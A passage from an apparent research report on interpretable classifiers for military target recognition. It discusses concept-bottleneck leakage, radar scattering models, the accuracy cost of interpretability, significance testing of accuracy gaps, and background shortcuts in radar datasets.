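The attributes also have to separate the classes that matter. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses attributes such as "white cross-shaped object" and "bright-winged silhouette" in a model that recognises aircraft and ships in overhead images. A person can see why these attributes suggest an aircraft but could not use them to tell a bomber from an airliner.

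### Hidden information in the attribute scores

A concept bottleneck model is interpretable only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Leakage is hidden information, in the scores or in a channel that bypasses them, that helps predict the class. It can raise accuracy while making the model's explanations false.

Suppose the "tracks" score is usually about 0.95 for tanks and about 0.85 for bulldozers. Both scores indicate that the vehicle has tracks, but training may lead the final step to treat anything above 0.90 as evidence of a tank. The screen then shows "tracks: yes" for both vehicles, while the model uses the exact score to help tell them apart. If an operator sees that a bulldozer has tracks and changes its score from 0.85 to 1, the model becomes more likely to call it a tank.

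*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this kind of leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true attribute, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the class. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score therefore leaks when it reveals more about the class than the true attribute does. A score can also carry information about other attributes, and some designs give the final step extra inputs.

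One remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained in separate stages with yes-or-no attributes are much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate. Some of the original models' accuracy may therefore have come from information that nobody could read.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues tried to find the source of this extra accuracy. CUB, the standard test for concept bottleneck models, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The team gave several classifiers only the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the species in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing and more than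 70 per cent for widely used concept bottleneck models on the same dataset.

The audit then changed parts of the design one at a time and measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the attribute scores. When the deep network computed each score from the whole picture, the classifier was 72 per cent accurate. When each score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the classifier's accuracy fell to 43 per cent, close to what was possible with the recorded attributes. Most of the additional information in the scores therefore came from outside the patch, for example from other parts of the bird. Smaller patches reduced the classifier's accuracy further, but they also made the attribute scores less accurate because they were too small to show a shape or pattern.

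Training the model to predict attributes and species together had a similar effect. With small patches, it raised accuracy on bird species from 43 to 55 per cent but reduced accuracy on attributes from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

The concept embedding model, another popular design, also lets information bypass the visible scores, through a longer list of hidden numbers attached to each attribute. It identified 76.9 per cent of the birds, but the visible scores alone were enough to identify only 69.7 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute described. This changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases but lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone watching the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

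The labels cause part of the problem, because the standard version of the dataset gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, even if the bird's wing is hidden. These labels disagree with the records for individual photographs in about 18 per cent of cases. A model can score perfectly on such attributes by recognising the species and giving the attributes listed for it. With these labels, rounding the attribute scores to yes or no barely reduced the information they contained about species. Even in a model limited to small patches, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes often came from the head, which is very distinctive. Labels for individual photographs reduced this bias but did not remove it.

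The MSTAR descriptions have the same weakness, because each one describes a vehicle type, not an individual image. A developer who used them as training labels would mark a T-72 as having a visible turret even in an image where a wall hid the turret. The model might then learn to report a turret whenever the hull looked like a T-72's. Reviewers would see a sensible reason for every correct answer, so they would probably discover the problem only when the model reported a turret on a civilian vehicle with a similar hull.

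The audit covers only birds, and one online worker labelled each photograph, often imperfectly. A good image model may detect finer evidence than those labels record, so 37.5 per cent is not an upper limit on the accuracy of models that really rely on the attributes. The team also did not test what happens when people correct the scores. The results still give a defence ministry good reason to ask a supplier how accurate the model is when given only the correct attributes. If that accuracy is far below the advertised figure, the attributes don't account for most of the performance.

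Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is sometimes necessary. If the attribute list leaves out something that distinguishes two classes, a model confined to the list will confuse them. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, and would identify where the extra accuracy comes from rather than always remove it. In a weapon, the extra accuracy might prevent strikes on civilians, which is a serious argument for keeping it. But a military that keeps it relies partly on a black box, so its lawyers should not treat the listed attributes as the full reasons for a strike.

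Cagliyan and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using written descriptions as the bottleneck. A large model that accepts images writes several captions for each picture, and software removes any class names. A separate classifier then reads only the captions, so it gets no information about the image from anywhere else. Anyone can check whether "long barrel on a rotating turret" fits the picture. However, the model that writes the captions is a black box. It could mention a turret because the rest of the vehicle resembles a tank, and an attribute score could be influenced in the same way.

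### Scattering components in radar images

People can't easily name the parts of a vehicle in a radar image, where a tank may appear as a cluster of bright spots. *Towards Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification* (2025) instead builds a concept bottleneck from physics, using the ways surfaces scatter radar waves. It is apparently the first concept bottleneck for polarimetric SAR, a form of radar that also records the orientation of the waves. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to vehicles, ships and aircraft.

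At high radar frequencies, the echo from an object is roughly the sum of echoes from a limited number of points, called scattering centres. Each centre has a position, a strength, a length and an orientation, and its echo changes with frequency in a characteristic way. The length and the frequency behaviour together indicate a simple shape. For example, an echo that grows in proportion to frequency suggests two flat surfaces meeting at a right angle if the centre has length, and three surfaces meeting at a corner if it has none. Other combinations suggest a cylinder, a sphere or an edge. The method distinguishes eight shapes in all.

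Given a radar image of a T-72 tank, the software first searches for the set of scattering centres whose combined echo best reproduces the measured signal. A gun barrel might appear as a cylinder, and the angle between two armour plates as a pair of flat surfaces. The software then sorts the centres into groups, six in most of the experiments, and draws a separate image of each.

A deep network converts the original image and the group images into large arrays of numbers called features. The original image's features mix all the groups, so a filtering module subtracts them layer by layer to make each layer resemble the features of one group. A second module repeats the separation more strictly with matrix factorisation, which breaks an array of numbers into simpler arrays that reproduce it when multiplied.

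In the final step, a single layer works like a simple scoring system, multiplying the separated features by learned weights and adding up the results for each vehicle type. Wang and colleagues compare this to recognising an apple as 0.35 × red + 0.40 × round + 0.25 × small. The classifier outputs the vehicle type with the highest total, such as "T-72" for a tank. An engineer can see how much each group of features counts towards each vehicle type and ask whether, for example, a high weight on cylinders makes sense for a howitzer.

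The shape names are less reliable than the apple example suggests. The software can either sort the centres strictly by shape or use a clustering algorithm to sort them by all their properties at once. A group formed the second way may contain several shapes, so an engineer could not simply call it "the cylinders".

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four public sets of radar images. The table gives the accuracy with the fewest and the most training images.

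| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy with the fewest images per class | Accuracy with the most images per class | Weakest class with the most images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10 ground targets | 80.70% (5 images) | 99.96% (220 images) | BTR-60 troop carrier, 99.49% |
| OpenSARShip | 6 ship types | 69.07% (10 images) | 85.14% (200 images) | General cargo ship, 0.00% |
| FUSAR-Ship | 5 ship types | 61.00% (10 images) | 78.21% (100 images) | Tanker, 20.53% |
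| SAR-AIRcraft | 6 aircraft types | 63.53% (10 images) | 90.67% (150 images) | Airbus A220 and A330, 87.22% |

The MSTAR result is close to perfect, but the test was easy. The training images came from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from one looking down at 15 degrees, and the ground around the vehicles can itself give away the class. With only five training images per class, which may be all that a military has of a new enemy vehicle, the method was wrong about one time in five. (The paper's text gives 79.26 per cent for this test, slightly below the 80.70 in its table.)

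With 200 training images per class, the method reached an overall accuracy of 85.14 per cent on OpenSARShip. It recognised more than 99 per cent of bulk carriers and container ships but none of the 165 general cargo ships, and its average recall over the six classes was only 66.44 per cent. If the unrecognised class had been hospital ships, a commander who saw only the overall accuracy would not have known that the software mislabelled every one of them.

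More training data did not reliably improve recognition of general cargo ships. The method recognised about a third of them with 50 training images per class and about a quarter with 80, but none with 60, 70, 90 or 100. Wang and colleagues describe the ship results as robust and do not discuss the complete failures. An interpretable model should make such failures easier to investigate, so comparing the weights for general cargo ships with those for the other ships would have been a useful test of the method.

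The separated features still come from a deep network, so the number that represents a cylinder is the network's encoding of an image of cylinders, not a measurement of their length or position. Wang and colleagues also train the network to push the features of different classes apart, because scattering components alone may not distinguish the classes well enough. This suggests that some of the accuracy comes from something other than the physical shapes. In the bird audit, training the attributes and the species together added hidden class information to the attribute scores, and the same could happen here. Engineers could check by training a simple classifier on only the fitted properties of the scattering centres and comparing its accuracy with the full method's.

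Wang and colleagues tested interpretability only with calculations. They showed that components from the same class resembled one another, that the separation introduced little numerical error, and that different vehicles had different patterns of weights. They report no test with operators, engineers or lawyers, so it is unknown whether anyone could use the weights to catch a wrong classification. They also acknowledge that finding the scattering centres in real time remains difficult. For now, the method is better suited to a radar-trained engineer examining a classifier before its adoption than to an operator during an attack.

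## How much accuracy interpretability costs

The accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes depends heavily on the data. On tables of measurements, such as speeds and lengths, an interpretable model often matches the best black box. On photographs, recent experiments have found gaps from less than half a percentage point to more than 13 points. Knowing why the gap disappears on some tasks can help a ministry estimate the gap on its own task.

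### Why there may be no gap

Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses the effect to explain how a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one.

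Their argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose loss is within a small margin ε (epsilon) of the lowest:

Rashomon set = all *f* in F for which L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*₀) + ε

F is the class of models, L(*f*) is the average loss of the model *f* on the training data, and *f*₀ is the best model in F. If the best tank classifier gets 10 per cent of the training images wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every classifier in F that gets at most 11 per cent wrong.

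Now take a complex class, such as large decision trees, and a simple class inside it, such as trees with only a few branches. Each model is a point in a space, and the distance between two points measures how much the models' outputs differ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Many complex models are good, so the Rashomon set fills a large part of the space.
2. A small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only slightly. If two models are a distance *d* apart, their losses differ by at most K × *d*, where K is a constant. A model that is comfortably within the margin therefore has a whole ball of other good models around it.
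3. A large set has room for many such balls, each of radius δ (delta), that do not overlap.
4. Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, so each ball contains a simple model.
5. Because the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different. The Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

Semenova and colleagues show how much the proportion of good models matters by imagining that the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, 526 draws give a 99 per cent chance that the best simple model comes close to the best complex one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the same chance takes 5,156 draws. But engineers do not choose interpretable models at random, and the simple models could all be among the inaccurate ones.

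The argument therefore assumes that simple models can approximate the complex ones. Semenova and colleagues support this assumption with results from approximation theory. One result covers functions made of N flat pieces, such as a decision tree with N leaves. For a model with *d* inputs, the guaranteed limit on the approximation error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/*d*), so halving it takes 2^*d* times as many pieces. That is eight times as many with three inputs, 1,024 times as many with ten, and 2^10,000 times as many for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. A short tree could still work on a particular set of images, but this result gives no reason to expect one.

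Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest training several standard algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and an interpretable model is worth looking for. A weapons developer could run this check before paying to build an interpretable model.

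### How noise narrows the gap

Noise can mean randomness in the labels that no model could predict. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that such noise helps to explain why good models are plentiful in some fields. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as its best one, which makes it easier to find one that people can read. The team proved that this share is larger for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed the same pattern on 19 datasets.

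Errors in the test labels can also shrink the measured accuracy gap directly. Suppose that one classifier misidentifies 5 per cent of vehicles and a simpler one 10 per cent, and that clerks choosing between two labels mislabel a random 20 per cent of the test images. The better classifier then disagrees with the label in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23 per cent of cases, and the simpler one in 26 per cent. The measured gap is 3 points instead of 5, although the simpler classifier still misidentifies twice as many vehicles.

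The smaller gap in accuracy is real if the outcome itself is unpredictable, as with loans and crime. But if the noise comes from careless labelling, a ministry that tests on those labels will underestimate how much less accurate the simpler model is.

### Tables of measurements

For a competition to explain black boxes, the credit-scoring company FICO supplied data on people's credit histories and whether they defaulted on a loan. The organisers believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-layer neural network was 72.2 per cent accurate and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, 72.3 per cent. An interpretable additive model reached 73.8 per cent. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which an algorithm found in 8.1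 seconds, reached about 72 per cent. Most scores varied by two or three points between test samples, so the exact ranking means little.

The models were equally accurate but relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled the figures for how much of their available credit people had used, the loss of one standard statistical model rose by 23 per cent, while that of the additive model did not change. Two target classifiers could likewise be equally accurate while one depended on a vehicle's length and the other on its heat. They would then fail in different conditions, so a ministry choosing between equally accurate models has good reason to check what information each one uses.

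The data on New York's power grid, where Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, were also very noisy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds that the task was to predict manhole fires and explosions, and that no complex method improved on logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of measurements.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up one learned curve for each measurement and some terms for pairs of measurements, had the highest average, 0.919. Two popular kinds of boosted trees both averaged 0.917. Two models designed to be more compact trailed these three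 by 0.006 to 0.014. A ministry that wants operators to memorise a few rules can therefore expect to give up slightly more accuracy than one that wants engineers to inspect a set of curves.

Black boxes are more accurate on some tabular datasets. In one comparison from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. The paper recommends keeping the black box in such cases and adding post-hoc explanations, because a simple predictor built from the explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box. This is evidence that explanations can describe a model's general behaviour, but it does not answer Rudin's objection that a user cannot tell whether the explanation of a particular output is wrong.

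### Military data that resemble tables

Radar and transponder tracks are easy to turn into tables. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) converts the position signals that ships broadcast into figures such as minimum, maximum and average speed. Measurements of enemy radars are also easy to tabulate. According to *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023), the main clue to a radar's type is the interval between its pulses, which may stay constant, drift or switch between several values. People could follow a model that uses figures like these.

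Published comparisons are scarce, partly because militaries keep data on radars secret. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, had to generate their own tracks of eight kinds of aircraft and missile. Their system was 88 per cent accurate using measurements such as speed, altitude and turn rate. But it combined a decision tree with neural networks and another method, so its score does not measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose.

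The best result for a simple model comes from a laboratory. In *Comparative Analysis of Radar Cross Section Based UAV Classification Techniques* (2021), Ezuma, Anjinappa and colleagues measured how strongly six commercial drones reflected radar waves from different angles, then compared 15 classifiers at various levels of added noise. When the signal was about twice as strong as the noise, a decision tree was 98.66 per cent accurate. On average, it did better than all the other classifiers, including four deep networks.

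However, the drones stood on a turntable in a chamber that absorbs stray echoes, and carried no payload except a camera. The deep networks were originally designed for photographs, so they may have been poorly suited to a one-dimensional radar signal. An accurate tree can also be hard to read. A reviewer would get little use from one with hundreds of branches, each testing the strength of an echo at some angle.

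Other radar experiments favour deep networks. *Segmentation of Drone Collision Hazards in Airborne RADAR Point Clouds Using PointNet* (2023) cites a comparison in which a neural network separated drones from other objects more accurately than a decision tree. *BladeSEI* (2026) describes a harder task, telling apart 12 transmitters of the same model by tiny differences in their raw pulses. A deep network called ResNet performed best as noise increased. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, it scored 0.71 out of 1 on plain pulses, while another deep network scored 0.31. When signal and noise were equally strong, every method performed about as well as guessing.

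These results suggest that the form of the data matters more than the type of sensor. A readable model has a good chance of matching a black box's accuracy if engineers have already turned the radar signal into a few meaningful measurements. If the classifier has to find the useful patterns in the raw signal, the task is closer to image recognition.

### Why images are harder

Rudin expects a weaker Rashomon effect for images, because their labels contain little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a very good model can be right almost every time, and weaker models are noticeably less accurate. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate computer vision.

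Not all military images fit this description. A sharp, close-range photograph of a tank leaves no doubt about the label. But in a thermal image where the vehicle covers only 20 pixels, a tank and a tracked crane may look so alike that no model can reliably tell them apart. The accuracy gap between the interpretable model and the black box might then be small, but only because both make many mistakes.

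*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) points out that engineers designed image features by hand for decades, until deep networks that learned their own features performed better. People recognise a tank at once but cannot express how they do it as a formula for pixels. Crook and colleagues conclude that some tasks probably involve patterns too complex for any simple model. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models partly avoid this problem by using a deep network for the first stage, but they still restrict what the later stages can use.

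### Gaps for prototype networks

On bird pictures, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than its black-box counterpart, but later designs vary widely. The table shows results from *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) for the same 200 bird species, all with the same type of deep network. Purity measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently a prototype matches the same part of a bird.

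| Prototype network | Accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |

The most accurate prototype network scores almost 11 points higher than the least accurate, so the choice of design can matter more than the 3.5 points by which ProtoPNet was less accurate than its black box. The two most accurate designs also have the lowest purity. A prototype that matches a head in one picture and a wing in another may help to identify the species, but people cannot easily say what it stands for.

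*Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) describes a newer network that makes its prototypes focus on different features of the bird itself. Its accuracy was 81.69 per cent, lower than ProtoPool's, but Lin judged it to have the best overall balance of accuracy, coverage of the bird and variety among prototypes.

Improving prototypes does not always reduce accuracy. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that splitting ten confused prototypes into separate ones, for example for the head and the wing, raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without any loss of accuracy. *OPAL* (2026) describes a network in which removing two components made the prototypes much less consistent and stable but barely changed accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could make the explanations worse without noticing.

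A small gap in accuracy shows that interpretability can be achieved with little loss of accuracy only if the network remains interpretable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says that building truly interpretable models that are as accurate as black boxes is an unresolved challenge.

### Gaps for concept bottleneck models

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more directly by comparing concept bottleneck models with a black box that used the same deep network without the bottleneck. One test involved 100 kinds of object (ImageNet100) and the other 365 kinds of scene (Places365). The middle column shows the effect of distillation, a training method that uses the black box as a teacher.

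| Dataset | Concept bottleneck model | The same with distillation | Black box | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 5.83 points |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 11.89 points |

On ImageNet100, even the improved bottleneck model made about two-thirds more mistakes than the black box (about 15 per 100 images, compared with 9). The difference is easier to overlook when the results are given as 85 and 91 per cent accuracy.

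The gap was much smaller with better components. Tapli and colleagues tried four deep networks for processing the images and four models for scoring how well each concept fits an image. With the older ResNet network, the gap on ImageNet100 ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points, depending on the scoring model. With the strongest network and its best scoring model, the gap was 0.42 points, as the bottleneck model reached 96.14 per cent and the black box 96.56 per cent. A ministry that measures a large gap should therefore try better components before it concludes that interpretability greatly reduces accuracy.

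But high accuracy can also mean that the model doesn't really rely on the concepts. Many recent designs compute concept scores from image features, and class scores from concept scores, only by multiplying by weights and adding. If *x* is the list of image features and A and B are the two sets of weights, the concept scores are A*x* and the class scores are B(A*x*), which equals (BA)*x*. The two steps therefore amount to one set of weights applied directly to the image features, and training can find weights that classify well whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still recognised over 85 per cent of the ImageNet100 images.

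The team solved this problem by inserting an operation that sets negative values to zero, which keeps the two steps from merging into one. With meaningless concepts, accuracy then fell by roughly 25 points, but it was still near 60 per cent on a task where guessing is right 1 per cent of the time. Much of the information in the scores must therefore have little to do with the concepts' names. A ministry could ask a supplier to repeat this test on its classifier. If the classifier remains almost as accurate with meaningless concepts, the real ones do not explain its performance.

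### Side channels and distillation

Some designers close the accuracy gap by adding a side channel, extra numbers that go straight from the deep network to the final step. These numbers aren't tied to named concepts, so they can carry information that the list of concepts leaves out. Tapli and colleagues object that this undermines interpretability, because part of each prediction no longer depends on concepts that people can understand.

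In the earlier example of a tank and a bulldozer, correcting the turret attribute lowered the tank's score to 0.9, below the bulldozer's 2.1. If a side channel adds 1.5 to the tank's score, the tank still scores 2.4 after the same correction, so the model still reports a tank. The operator has corrected the only visible mistake, and the screen does not show why the output has not changed.

Distillation can narrow the accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a black box without adding hidden inputs. The designer first trains a black box, the teacher, and then trains the interpretable model to match the teacher's scores as well as the correct labels. For a picture labeled "howitzer", the teacher might give 0.80 to howitzer, 0.15 to tank and 0.05 to truck, so the interpretable model also learns how similar the classes look. In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, distillation closed about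 a third of the gap on ImageNet100 but only an eighth on Places365.

Distillation is a better option than a side channel because it leaves the model's form unchanged. It can still pass on the teacher's mistakes, and it may also cause the student's concept scores to carry hidden information about the class. Tapli and colleagues recommend further research into whether this happens. A supplier that uses distillation should therefore repeat the leakage tests afterwards.

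### The cost in time and expertise

Crook and colleagues criticise the Rashomon argument on three grounds. They see no independent reason to assume that Rashomon sets are large in every field or that large sets contain simple models. They add that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. Even if a simple, accurate model exists, engineers may not be able to find it, because no known method finds the best decision tree quickly in every case.

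Researchers have largely answered these objections for tabular data. The work on noise gives a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in some fields, and the credit-scoring tree had only seven leaves and took seconds to find. Rudin and colleagues report that algorithms can now compute whole Rashomon sets of small trees or scoring systems within minutes for most problems of reasonable size. All three objections still apply to image data.

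Even on tabular data, interpretable models can take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that the ones that explicitly search for compact models take significantly longer to train. But computing time is rarely the main expense. Rudin's team in New York made its largest gains by discussing results with power engineers and revising the data, which requires scarce experts and many rounds of work.

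Crook and colleagues therefore describe a three-way trade-off between accuracy, explainability and development time. With more time, a team may improve both accuracy and explainability, but with a fixed deadline it may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. They also insist that, for a fair comparison, if one team spends a year refining an interpretable model, a second team should have a year to study and explain the black box.

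A military buyer that compared a black box refined over two years with an interpretable model built in a month would mostly be measuring the difference in effort. To make the comparison fairer, a contract could give both teams the same data, budget and deadline. If the interpretable model were still less accurate but improving quickly, the buyer could pay for more development instead of accepting the gap as permanent, though in a war it might not have time.

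Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that people can often resolve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once they specify where and why they will use a model, because either one model is good enough in both respects or the evidence clearly favours one option. For a weapon, the specification would have to include the sensor, the range and the types of vehicle, since a general claim about "AI target recognition" is too vague to test.

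### Combining learned perception with readable rules

A military could also combine a black box that interprets sensor data with readable rules that decide what to do. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose such a design for a hypothetical targeting system. Learned models would list the possible attacks and predict the results of each one. Explicit rules would then reject any attack that failed a legal test. One rule would reject an attack if the expected civilian harm divided by the expected military advantage exceeded a limit. Engineers would test the learned part statistically, and lawyers could check the rules.

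The rules would be readable, but their inputs would come from the black box. Suppose the limit on the ratio of expected civilian harm to military advantage is 0.5, and the learned part classifies a vehicle as a tank, with an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 2. The ratio is 0.2, so the attack passes. If the vehicle is really a bus full of civilians, the advantage is zero and the harm is far greater, but the calculation does not use those numbers. In the proposed design, even the figures for harm and advantage come from a model trained on human ratings. The rules make it easier to find an error in the legal reasoning, but they do not reduce the number of false positives caused by misclassification.

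Kwik and colleagues present a structure, not a working system, and make no claim about how feasible it is. They expect some parts, such as distinguishing military from civilian aircraft, to become practical much sooner than distinguishing combatants from civilians.

Bhutia and colleagues built a simpler hybrid, in which learned models identify the type of aircraft and a rule-based step then labels its behaviour as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The behaviour labels were more accurate (93 per cent) than the aircraft types (88 per cent), presumably because confusing two similar fighters often does not change the label. *Logic Rules Meet Deep Learning* (2021) describes another hybrid, a ship classifier that applies learned rules to the ship's dimensions and to features from a deep network. People can understand a rule about a ship's width, but a rule about an unnamed network feature is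 no easier to understand than the network. A buyer should therefore ask whether the rules are readable and what their inputs mean.

### Gaps too small to measure

When both models are very accurate, a test may contain too few mistakes to show which is better. Suppose that a classifier is 99 per cent accurate on 3,203 test images, so it gets about 32 wrong. The standard error of its accuracy, a measure of how much the score would vary between random samples of images, is:

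√(0.99 × 0.01 / 3,203) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent results is √2 times that of a single result, or 0.25 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times this figure, which is about half a point, or 16 images. If a supplier advertises 99.3 per cent for a black box and 99.0 per cent for an interpretable model, the 0.3-point difference is not good evidence that the black box is more accurate.

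Testing both models on the same images can reveal smaller differences, because only the images on which the models disagree matter. Suppose the interpretable model makes all 32 of the black box's mistakes and 10 more. The gap is only 0.3 points, but if the models were equally accurate, all ten disagreements would favour the same model in about one test in 500. If the models instead disagree on 50 images and the black box is right on 30 of them, the gap is again 0.3 points, but chance could easily explain it. A ministry should therefore ask for the results on each image as well as the overall scores.

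All these calculations assume that the images are independent, but a radar test set may contain hundreds of images of the same few vehicles from slightly different angles. A model that fails on one image will probably fail on similar ones, so the real uncertainty is greater than calculated.

A study that finds no accuracy gap may have been too small to detect one. Medical researchers deal with this by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set this margin at 0.005 in AUC. The interpretable model scored 0.8430 and the black boxes up to 0.8440, and the study ruled out the interpretable model being worse than any of them by more than the margin. When accuracy is this similar, other differences could decide the choice. The interpretable model took 0.1 seconds to score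 88,413 people, while one of the black boxes took more than 19 minutes, a difference that would matter on a small munition with little computing power.

A ministry could set separate margins of this kind for false positives and false negatives, but small margins require large tests. It would need about 76,000 images for each model to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two independent results near 99 per cent. Most militaries will not have that many independent images of a new enemy vehicle, so they may have to choose a classifier without knowing whether there is a small difference in accuracy.

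## Accuracy in new terrain and under enemy deception

Even a test large enough to measure a small accuracy gap can be a poor predictor of accuracy in war. Test images usually come from the same places and sensors as the training images, while battlefield images come from different places and sensors. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. It is especially harmful if the classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object, such as the ground around a vehicle. If part of a black box's lead in a test comes from a shortcut, it may lose that lead in new terrain or even become less accurate than the interpretable model.

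### What the ground gives away

Researchers have known for two decades that the ground in MSTAR, the public set of radar images behind many near-perfect scores, helps identify the vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the finding to papers from 2004 and 2005, which showed that several recognition methods scored well because the same ground appeared in the training and test images. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing used heat maps to examine a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

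Belloni and colleagues later removed the ground from the images they showed to a trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27 per cent). Part of that fall may have occurred because the network had never seen such images. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2 per cent accuracy for images of the vehicle alone, so the vehicle contains enough information to identify it, but Belloni's network had also learned to use other parts of the image.

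*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much eight networks depended on the ground around the vehicle in radar images. The study divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, then calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score for the correct class when that region is added to different combinations of the others. The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. A buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that depended most on the ground. Its accuracy was 98.19 per cent, and the ground contributed 49.69 per cent, compared with 27.35 per cent for the vehicle.

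One cause was the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground, which varied by vehicle type in a similar way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still relied on its texture.

### The same test on newer data

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a much larger dataset meant to replace MSTAR. A radar carried by a drone imaged 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. One might expect a network trained on such varied surroundings to learn the vehicles themselves.

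Shaya tested this by training ConvNeXt, a modern image network, on three versions of the images. One showed the whole image, one had a black square over the vehicle, and one showed only the area inside that square. The test images had the same masks as the training images. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. For the two right-hand columns, the network trained only on sandstone and bare soil, and the new scenes were the city, the factory and the woodland.

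| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, ordinary test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |

On MSTAR, the black square left only a border 16 pixels wide. The network identified the right vehicle from that border almost three times in four, compared with one time in ten for guessing. On the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test, it was right 63.3 per cent of the time with the vehicle hidden, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

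These background scores measure how much information the ground carries, but not how much a network relies on it when the vehicle is also visible. On new scenes, hiding most of the ground raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, with gains in all three settings, so the network must have been relying on the ground in a way that caused errors.

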